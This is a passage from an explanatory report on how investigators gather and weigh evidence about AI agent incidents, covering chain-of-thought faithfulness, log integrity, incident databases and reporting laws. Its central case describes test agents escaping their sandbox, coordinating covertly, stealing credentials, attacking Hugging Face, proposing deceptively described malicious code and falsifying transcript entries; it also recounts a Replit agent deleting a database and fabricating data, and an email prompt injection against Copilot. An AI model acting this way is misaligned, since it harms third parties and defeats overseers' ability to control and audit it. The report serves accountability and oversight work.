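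In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as suppression, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave no room for an explanation. Either way, someone who saves only the agent's final messages will lose most of what the model wrote about its influences.

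The reasoning the product displays may also be incomplete. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the sessions held summaries rather than the original reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests can mislead, since a chain of thought may be faithful without naming the hint. A model may also reach its answer another way and mention the hint only when checking that answer. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a lie. But an influence that the text leaves out is just as hard for an investigator to find, whether or not the text counts as faithful.

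Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a malicious instruction on a web page made an agent leak a file, then finds no mention of the page in the agent's chain of thought. If real influences of this kind appear in the chain of thought 70% of the time and false ones never do, the lack of a mention should lower her estimate to 23%. If real ones appear only 25% of the time, it should lower her estimate only to 43%. A mention of the instruction would be a strong lead, which she could check by looking for the instruction on the page itself.

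### Is an agent's account of itself testimony?

Courts require a witness to take an oath and to have personal knowledge. The second requirement is more useful for assessing an agent's account, because an agent cannot meaningfully take an oath when punishment for perjury means nothing to it. An agent's account of its actions is, at best, a reading of a transcript that the investigator can also read. Smyth and colleagues found many false accounts even though the agent had access to the correct record. An agent's account of its reasons would be more valuable if the model could observe its own workings.

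Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets several conditions for such self-observation. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model that correctly describes itself as a language model may only be repeating its training. The model must also have some internal access to the state, rather than inferring it from its earlier output.

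To test this, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the most favourable strength and position. Even when they succeeded, they often added details about the experience that nobody could verify.

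In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model called the word intentional. Its answer depended on its internal activity but could still be wrong about who caused the output, since Lindsey had inserted the word both times.

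*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is harsher, arguing that language models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs. It also notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. An agent asked why it deleted a file a week ago generates new text, which may not depend at all on what caused the deletion.

Asking an agent to explain its decisions can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the errors that predictors made without them. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests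 that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. The explanations were also for single judgements about short descriptions, and an agent that has worked for hours may explain itself less well.

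An agent's account is therefore worth recording as a lead, together with the exact question that prompted it. Investigators should not treat it as testimony, because the agent may not know what it is describing. They can also run the same model again with one detail changed to see whether it behaves differently, which they can't do with a human witness. This takes many runs, because the results vary by chance.

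### The information needed to find a cause

To plan such tests, an investigator needs some idea of what could have gone wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields and divide possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffold.
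- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. In the Replit case, the agent could reach live data while developing the app because SaaStr and Replit used one database for both development and live data, which is a contextual factor. The agent's lack of access to the backup documentation could count as a system factor. Misinterpreting an empty query result would be a cognitive error. Each would need a different remedy, and Replit announced changes including separate databases and access to the documentation.

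Ezell and colleagues then identify the information investigators could use to test these explanations. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of the scaffold's components, including any chain of thought. With system documentation and access, investigators can learn how the developer built and changed the agent, and can rerun it. Information about tools covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, the tool's state and the errors it returned.

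Public reports rarely contain any of this. Incident databases rely mainly on news articles and voluntary submissions, whose writers often cannot see the logs. Developers can see them, but have little incentive to publish evidence of their own mistakes and the same reasons for secrecy as in an audit. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices described what the flaw allowed, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied.

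They recommend dividing the material between the report and an archive that investigators can request.

| Kind of information | Include in the report | Retain for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs or relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Details of training, tests and safeguards, and a log of changes to each version |
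| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what the tool returned, and its state before, during and after |

This is a sensible compromise, because a reader of the public report can at least see which version was involved and what evidence exists. But it depends on someone keeping the archive. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a policy violation. Under agreements with some customers, it stored nothing. A company that notices a problem after six weeks could find that the best evidence has been deleted. Ezell and colleagues propose longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. They also acknowledge that no secure system exists for sharing such material between organisations and that privacy law may limit what a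 company can keep.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A log is most useful when it is complete. Command-line programs for coding agents store the work of subagents in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to add those records to the main transcript. In the runs where models could choose, two of them used subagents 74 times out of 100. Without the extra records, a file that a subagent had read would appear unread, and an accurate report by the main agent would look false. Numbering entries in sequence helps reveal gaps, but not activity that the software never recorded.

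The times must also be accurate. Suppose a user tells an agent at 14:02 to stop, and the agent deletes a table at 14:03. If the database's clock is two minutes slow, its log will put the deletion at 14:01, and the agent will appear to have acted before the order. Investigators should record how far off each clock was before they combine logs from several machines.

Agents have sometimes altered or fabricated records. SFist (2025), for example, reported that the Replit agent had produced false data. The scaffold should therefore send each log entry immediately to storage that the agent has no permission to change. That protects the log from the agent but not from the company's staff, who may have reasons to edit it. A second copy with another organisation, or a matching log from a tool provider, offers some protection against both.

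After an incident, someone should preserve the original log file and start a chain of custody, recording who exported the file, when, and with what filters. An investigator should calculate the file's hash as soon as she receives it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file, but it cannot reveal edits made before it was first calculated.

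A log that meets all these conditions is first-hand evidence of the actions it recorded. In the Replit case, it could show that a query returned no rows, that a delete command followed, and which account sent the command. It could not show that the agent panicked. SaaStr's report of the incident uses that word in quotation marks, but the word came from the agent's own explanation. To find out whether the empty result caused the deletion, an investigator could rerun the agent on copies of the database with and without rows in that table. If the agent deleted data only when the table was empty, that would be good evidence that the empty result caused the deletion, but not that the agent panicked.

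## What did investigators of the 2026 Hugging Face attack see for themselves?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 700 agents, whereas investigators of the Replit incident had only one agent and one user to consider. OpenAI was running the 700 agents but did not learn that they were involved until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where they found leaked credentials for Hugging Face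 accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, relied on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company worked out from these that the intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between several internal systems over a weekend. It also recognised that the intruder was an automated agent system, apparently built on software for security research, which was close to the truth. But it did not know which AI model the intruder used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

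*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them by matching its own platform logs with logs from a code sandbox that the agent had used, so even the victim's account relied partly on records from outside its own platform.

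OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face lacked, including the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another, but it did not know to look for a break-in. A security alert on 27 June had led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

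A separate alert led investigators to the link. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

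Matching credentials could have been a coincidence, because some of the ones the agents used had been in a public dataset where any intruder could find them. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and a second attacker would have been very unlikely to leave both. Nobody had to rely on an agent's account of its actions, and the comparison worked because the two companies had collected their records separately.

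OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face could not have identified the models from its servers, which recorded what the agents did there but not which model produced the commands.

### Six days at OpenAI

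OpenAI also let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

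Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data. The NTSB's witness group on flight 800 also depended on another organisation's files, but it received summaries written by FBI agents, while Wijk and colleagues received the records themselves.

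The investigators also could not query the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not rerun it to test, for example, whether agents with solvable tasks would still have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too.

The transcripts helped establish why the agents attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents' reasoning supported this, but reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model. The order of events is stronger evidence. Agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task within hours of setting up the main message board on 8 July, so by 11 July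 they had little need to steal answers.

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they did not just submit the codes. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not set up any such check. Hugging Face's logs alone could not have revealed the agents' mistake, since an agent looking for answers and one looking for details of the scorer might download the same private dataset.

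### What OpenAI "stated" and "attested"

Wijk and colleagues word their own findings differently from what they were told. "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested" mark claims from the company, and "our understanding" often marks something they believed but had not established themselves. The table gives examples.

| Claim | Source given in the report | What the investigators had to check it against |
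|---|---|---|
| Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | The investigators' own count | The copy of the message board |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI attested it | The transcripts, which showed no sign of redaction |
| They were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI attested it | One transcript from that period |
| The main model was not intended for production | OpenAI stated it | No access to the model |
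| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | OpenAI stated it | Hugging Face's account, and transcripts of agents losing access |

The end date is the best supported of OpenAI's claims, because Hugging Face had its own records of when it shut the agents out. The transcripts alone would have been less clear. One agent that lost access around then got an error message, reasoned that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait.

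The claim about late June and early July is much weaker. OpenAI said it had wiped the earlier message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, so the investigators could not read what agents had written there. Without the word "attested", a reader would not know that the statement "no critical steps are missing" came from the company under investigation.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before the two reports came out on 26 August, so readers can compare them. Both say that an agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 a.m. on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, but OpenAI counts 14. The agent may have found two first and the rest later, or someone may have miscounted.

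Both accounts rely on OpenAI's records, so the matching time is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. The investigators also relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in, and agreement between the reports on those details adds no further evidence.

### How much of the evidence did they have?

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a reasonable way to find agents that had attacked, but a poor way to learn how many other agents had done so, and it probably favoured methods OpenAI already knew about.

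To measure the gap, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the writer's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

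The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI went ahead with the existing sets because collecting more would take time. On 7 August the investigators submitted a draft warning that they might have missed important events. Five days later OpenAI invited them back to see a larger set. The clear statement of what was missing seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the original request, though OpenAI's own estimate of 30% must have helped.

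The new set contained all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board, whether or not the agent had done anything suspicious. The investigators did not learn until this third visit that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and they found this only in small tests.

The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely writer of six more, leaving one with no known source. If the transcripts had covered the writers of only 95% of messages, a sample of this size would have left one or none unexplained about 4% of the time. This supports the investigators' estimate that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

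Some of the agents' transcripts stopped early, and others had gaps because the agent's software environment had reset. In two cases, the board held messages from an agent whose transcript did not show it writing them, and the agent later reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

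This method could not find agents that never used the main board, because both the random messages and the new transcripts came from that board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through datasets on Hugging Face. The first 285 transcripts partly made up for this gap, since OpenAI had not chosen them only for their use of the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not examine it carefully.

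Agents could also have deleted or changed messages on the board before it was copied. OpenAI stated that it made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and the transcripts showed only failed attempts, but their transcripts did not cover 19 July.

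The transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times, not the time of each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by checking the computer's clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

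That test was easier than the real task, because known times tended to cluster. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. The sample was small, but this was a better check because the times came from records the investigators had not used. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack around midday on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if their actions were a minute apart.

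### What the AI analysts got wrong

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves, but often had to rely on an AI agent's account of the surrounding events.

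The investigators caught several mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and an early search for deception missed the falsified entries. They expected that other errors remained, and thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

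A reader who saw only those summaries would have underestimated how deceptive the agents were. The investigators could correct this case because they had the transcript, but they warn that summaries may have made other anecdotes in their report too charitable to the agents. They also suspect that the summaries made the agents seem more impressive and better organised than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Cotra said the researchers did not believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model would have been a useful check. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, after commercial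 models refused to process the attack data. A model of that kind could in principle have read OpenAI's transcripts on site.

Some headline numbers depended more on AI judgement than others. A text search for the board's address found the roughly 1,200 agents that used it. The count of about 700 attackers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read every transcript and marked those that showed an agent attacking Hugging Face or helping to do so. An agent that only looked for leaked credentials could count as an attacker under that definition.

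The number of messages also depended on the method. Matching text patterns and trying to reassemble the files gave a little over 70,000 messages and files. A second database, which AI analysts built from the transcripts, contained about 110,000. Wijk and colleagues think the larger number includes duplicates and messages that agents tried to post but couldn't. They were right to use the smaller number, since it came from messages that had reached the board.

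### Who decided what the public could read

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These included which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' original reasoning to 30 passages, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

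Critics argued that a report on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI could refuse to invite the same investigators next time, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism, and it could still take credit for allowing outside scrutiny. Some wanted investigators with access and editorial freedom like the NTSB's.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied much more data, including the evidence that let them measure what they had been missing.

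A notice on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot check this, but the assurance is more reliable from the investigators than it would be from OpenAI, because the investigators had seen what OpenAI took out. They also mark many of the redactions where they occur, so readers can see, for instance, that some context about how OpenAI trained the main model is missing.

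The limits on scope weakened the investigation more. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although Axios noted that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. OpenAI's post-mortem describes how a message board emerged during training runs in May and June. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account to judge whether the company should have acted sooner.

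OpenAI's account has some value because the company disclosed facts that make it look bad, including its decision on 27 June to let the test continue and its admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. An outside investigator would want to read the messages that staff exchanged in June and interview the people on call, because neither the transcripts nor the message board could show what those people knew.

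The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced fewer of these obstacles when it reported in August 2026 on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests. It had run the tests and held the logs, so it did not need the company under investigation to choose which logs to share. Wijk and colleagues cite its report when they note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. But the Institute had designed the tests it was examining, so, like OpenAI, it had an interest in whether its own safeguards were found to be at fault.

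## What evidence do AI incident databases and reporting laws accept?

Few AI incidents lead to an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where outsiders read the agents' transcripts. For most others, the public record is a set of news articles that editors or software have collected in a database. The people who run these databases cannot demand a company's logs or question a witness, so they routinely accept second-hand evidence. Newer laws require companies, which have better evidence, to report incidents to the authorities, but only in the most serious cases.

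### How an article becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that Sean McGregor began building in 2018, inspired by aviation accident records. Anyone can submit a source, and editors decide what to do with it. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) distinguish a report, which is a source document such as a news article or court filing, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of an event. An incident can have many reports attached.

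An editor first checks that the source describes a specific event that caused harm or nearly did. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the database already has the event, the editor adds the new source to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" for unconfirmed claims. The database's editors do not decide whether the claims are true.

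Editors choosing the first source for a new incident should prefer a public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure. Their second choice should be independent journalism with clear sourcing, and their third should be local or specialist coverage with facts reported nowhere else. A first-hand post on social media ranks fourth, and editors should use one only when it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

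That order suits editors who can't interview anyone, though it seems at odds with a rule that prefers eyewitnesses. They can't ask a stranger online how she knows what she claims, while a court filing at least has a named author who may face penalties for lying. Atherton and McGregor add that an institution's document can be authoritative about what the institution did and still describe who was responsible in a way that protects the institution.

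The editors treat ten articles about one crash as one incident, which avoids one of the errors in the forklift example. They are also told to avoid rewrites that add no reporting. For each source, they fill in the address, title, author, dates and text, but there is no field for how the writer learned of the event. A reader has to check the articles, which the database preserves in full, to find out whether five newspapers interviewed five people or copied one news agency.

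### Software that reads the news

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, runs a monitor with far less human editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and unrelated news. The models also classify the individual articles, and if those labels differ, the monitor uses the most common one.

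In such a vote, three newspapers that reprint one agency's mistake would outvote the local reporter who went to the scene. A model also writes the title and summary from the top three articles, which the software ranks by each outlet's prominence in its country. A prominent outlet may well be more careful, but it isn't necessarily closer to the event.

The OECD monitor's software writes the summary when it adds the incident, and it attaches new articles for only four days. A correction that appears in the second week is likely to become a separate event. This may be why the monitor's entry on the Replit incident still referred to permanent data loss after Jason Lemkin had recovered his database. The OECD tells users that it does not verify the articles' accuracy. It is developing a form for direct submissions and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

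The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and covers 1,600 incidents (MIT AI Incident Tracker, *How is AI harming us?*). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. A language model first summarises the articles about an incident, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk. In a second request, the model rates how severe each harm was, using only that list.

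Mylius kept the articles out of the second step because their commentary had contributed to wrong classifications. This keeps dramatic headlines from influencing the rating, but if the first step omits or invents a harm, the second step can't detect the error. In spot checks, the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, which helps people find its mistakes.

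*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) reports a pilot test in which two human experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts then settled on shared answers. The best model, after the team revised its instructions, agreed with those answers at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other.

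The team tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. The experts also had to ignore anything they knew beyond the articles. The test can therefore show that a model reads news coverage about as well as a person, but both would repeat an article's errors.

### One incident and four retellings

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had circulated over the summer. The database lists this as Incident 597, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses it as a case study. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private group chats, but the police recovered none.

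Suppose a student who saw an image told a parent, and the parent told a journalist. The table follows the student's account along this route.

| Who or what gives the account | What the account relies on | Retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The image | 0 |
| Parent | What the student said | 1 |
| Journalist | What the parent said | 2 |
| Database editor | The article | 3 |
| MIT's model, summarising the harms | The article | 3 |
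| MIT's model, rating their severity | Its own list of harms | 4 |

If a journalist interviewed the student, there would be one fewer step. The last two steps weaken the evidence less than spoken retellings do, because anyone who doubts the rating can check the article, although they can't trace the article back to the image.

Even the student had first-hand knowledge of only part of the claim. She knew what the picture showed, but she could not tell by looking which program had made it, or perhaps whether AI had been involved. To establish that, an investigator would need the file, the maker's phone or account, or a confession.

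The missing images are only weak evidence that the story was false. The school's response included dealing with the deletion of the alleged images, so the files may have been gone before the police looked for them. A database that required an image would have left out an incident that frightened families and led to calls for new laws. But the 21 reports tagged as responses to the incident are not 21 confirmations of it, because a parent or legislator can react to the story without having seen anything.

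### What news coverage leaves out

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Since 2023 the editors had tried to tag official responses from the companies or people responsible, to learn what had gone wrong. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response, and only five were official statements volunteered by the developer or deployer.

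Many of the rest recorded other people's reactions or a quotation that a journalist had obtained. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher's spokesperson passed on the supplier's assurance that humans had written them. This was second-hand evidence, even though it came from the company. The five official statements, including a Microsoft blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, acknowledged a problem. According to Richards and colleagues, none of the five explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

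The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. It ranged from 1 to 58 and often depended on one energetic contributor, who told the researchers about stopping when further articles added nothing new or when time ran out. Similarly, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a fall in reports in 2022 to how the database collected them rather than to a drop in incidents.

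Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in both databases. The OECD's monitor linked 600 US incidents to workers between January 2023 and August 2024, with 6,744 news reports. The incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, at a time when Hollywood strikes over AI were receiving heavy coverage. Ledford thinks relying on news risks overrepresenting such sectors. A film star's complaint about a copied voice will attract more reporters than a warehouse worker's complaint about a shift schedule, but Ledford had no independent count of harm in each industry and so couldn't measure the size of the overrepresentation.

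News articles also disagree about what an incident was. Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down female applicants. Some articles Ledford examined blamed sexist data, while others said such software outperformed human judgement. Ledford had to read the articles in the AI Incident Database to judge which incidents concerned labour, and counted 57 out of 721.

These biases make trends hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a rising share of it, some a declining share, and others an intermittent one. A declining share might mean that a harm has become rarer, or that editors have lost interest in it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news are probably overrepresented, and that the counts cannot be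 used as rates of risk.

### The case for using public sources

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) answer such criticism by saying that editors often have only public sources. They also doubt that compulsory reporting would fill every gap, because a company may not have logged what its system did, a customer may have modified the system, or someone may have destroyed the records. Nor can anyone directly observe what would have happened without the AI.

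McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why companies have contributed so little. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over a candid account of how its product hurt someone, so the people who understand a failure best have a reason not to write it down. He concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not shared incident data as he had hoped.

This is a convincing defence of accepting news articles, but a less convincing reason for leaving readers to work out how strong the evidence is. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme that marks each technical cause as known or potential and stores the passage that supports it. By 2024, experts had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

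### What companies must report

Reporting laws put the duty on the organisation most likely to have the logs. The EU AI Act applies it to serious incidents, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

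The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice describes how the makers of those models can meet their duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models and cover a narrower set of critical safety incidents.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
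|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident | Up to 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Postponed |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Underlying legal duty began in August 2025 |
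| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, to a state office | The developer learns of or determines the incident | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

National Law Review reported that amendments in July 2026 moved the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

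None of these rules requires anyone at the company to have seen the harm. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider, which then reports what it learned from its customer. A provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first if it lacks some of the facts. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

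The code of practice is the most explicit about outside sources. It suggests that companies look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and that they give users and other companies a way to report problems. An article in the AI Incident Database could therefore prompt a company to search its own logs.

The code also calls for the most evidence. A company should describe the chain of events, the harm, the evidence of its model's involvement and, once it has analysed the cause, the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. It should keep its documentation for at least five years. An SB 53 report needs only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to attach a log. Members of the public can use the same state reporting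 system, so an employee's or customer's account can reach the office even if the company sends nothing.

The Californian law does not define "discovering", so a developer that receives a credible but unverified complaint could arguably have discovered an incident or not. New York's legislature addressed this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned facts that gave them a reasonable belief that it had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced an amended version that December, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. On a natural reading, determining this could take a company longer than forming a reasonable belief.

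OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face three days before it connected the attack to its own agents. If the attack had qualified under all these rules, a duty that began when the company knew of its own involvement would have started three days later than one that began when it knew of the attack. A company with weaker monitoring might never have made the connection, in which case the first duty would not have started at all.

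McGregor points out that the European and Californian reporting duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect and analyse incident data at scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have routines for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to fear lawsuits.

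### When a carmaker hears about a crash

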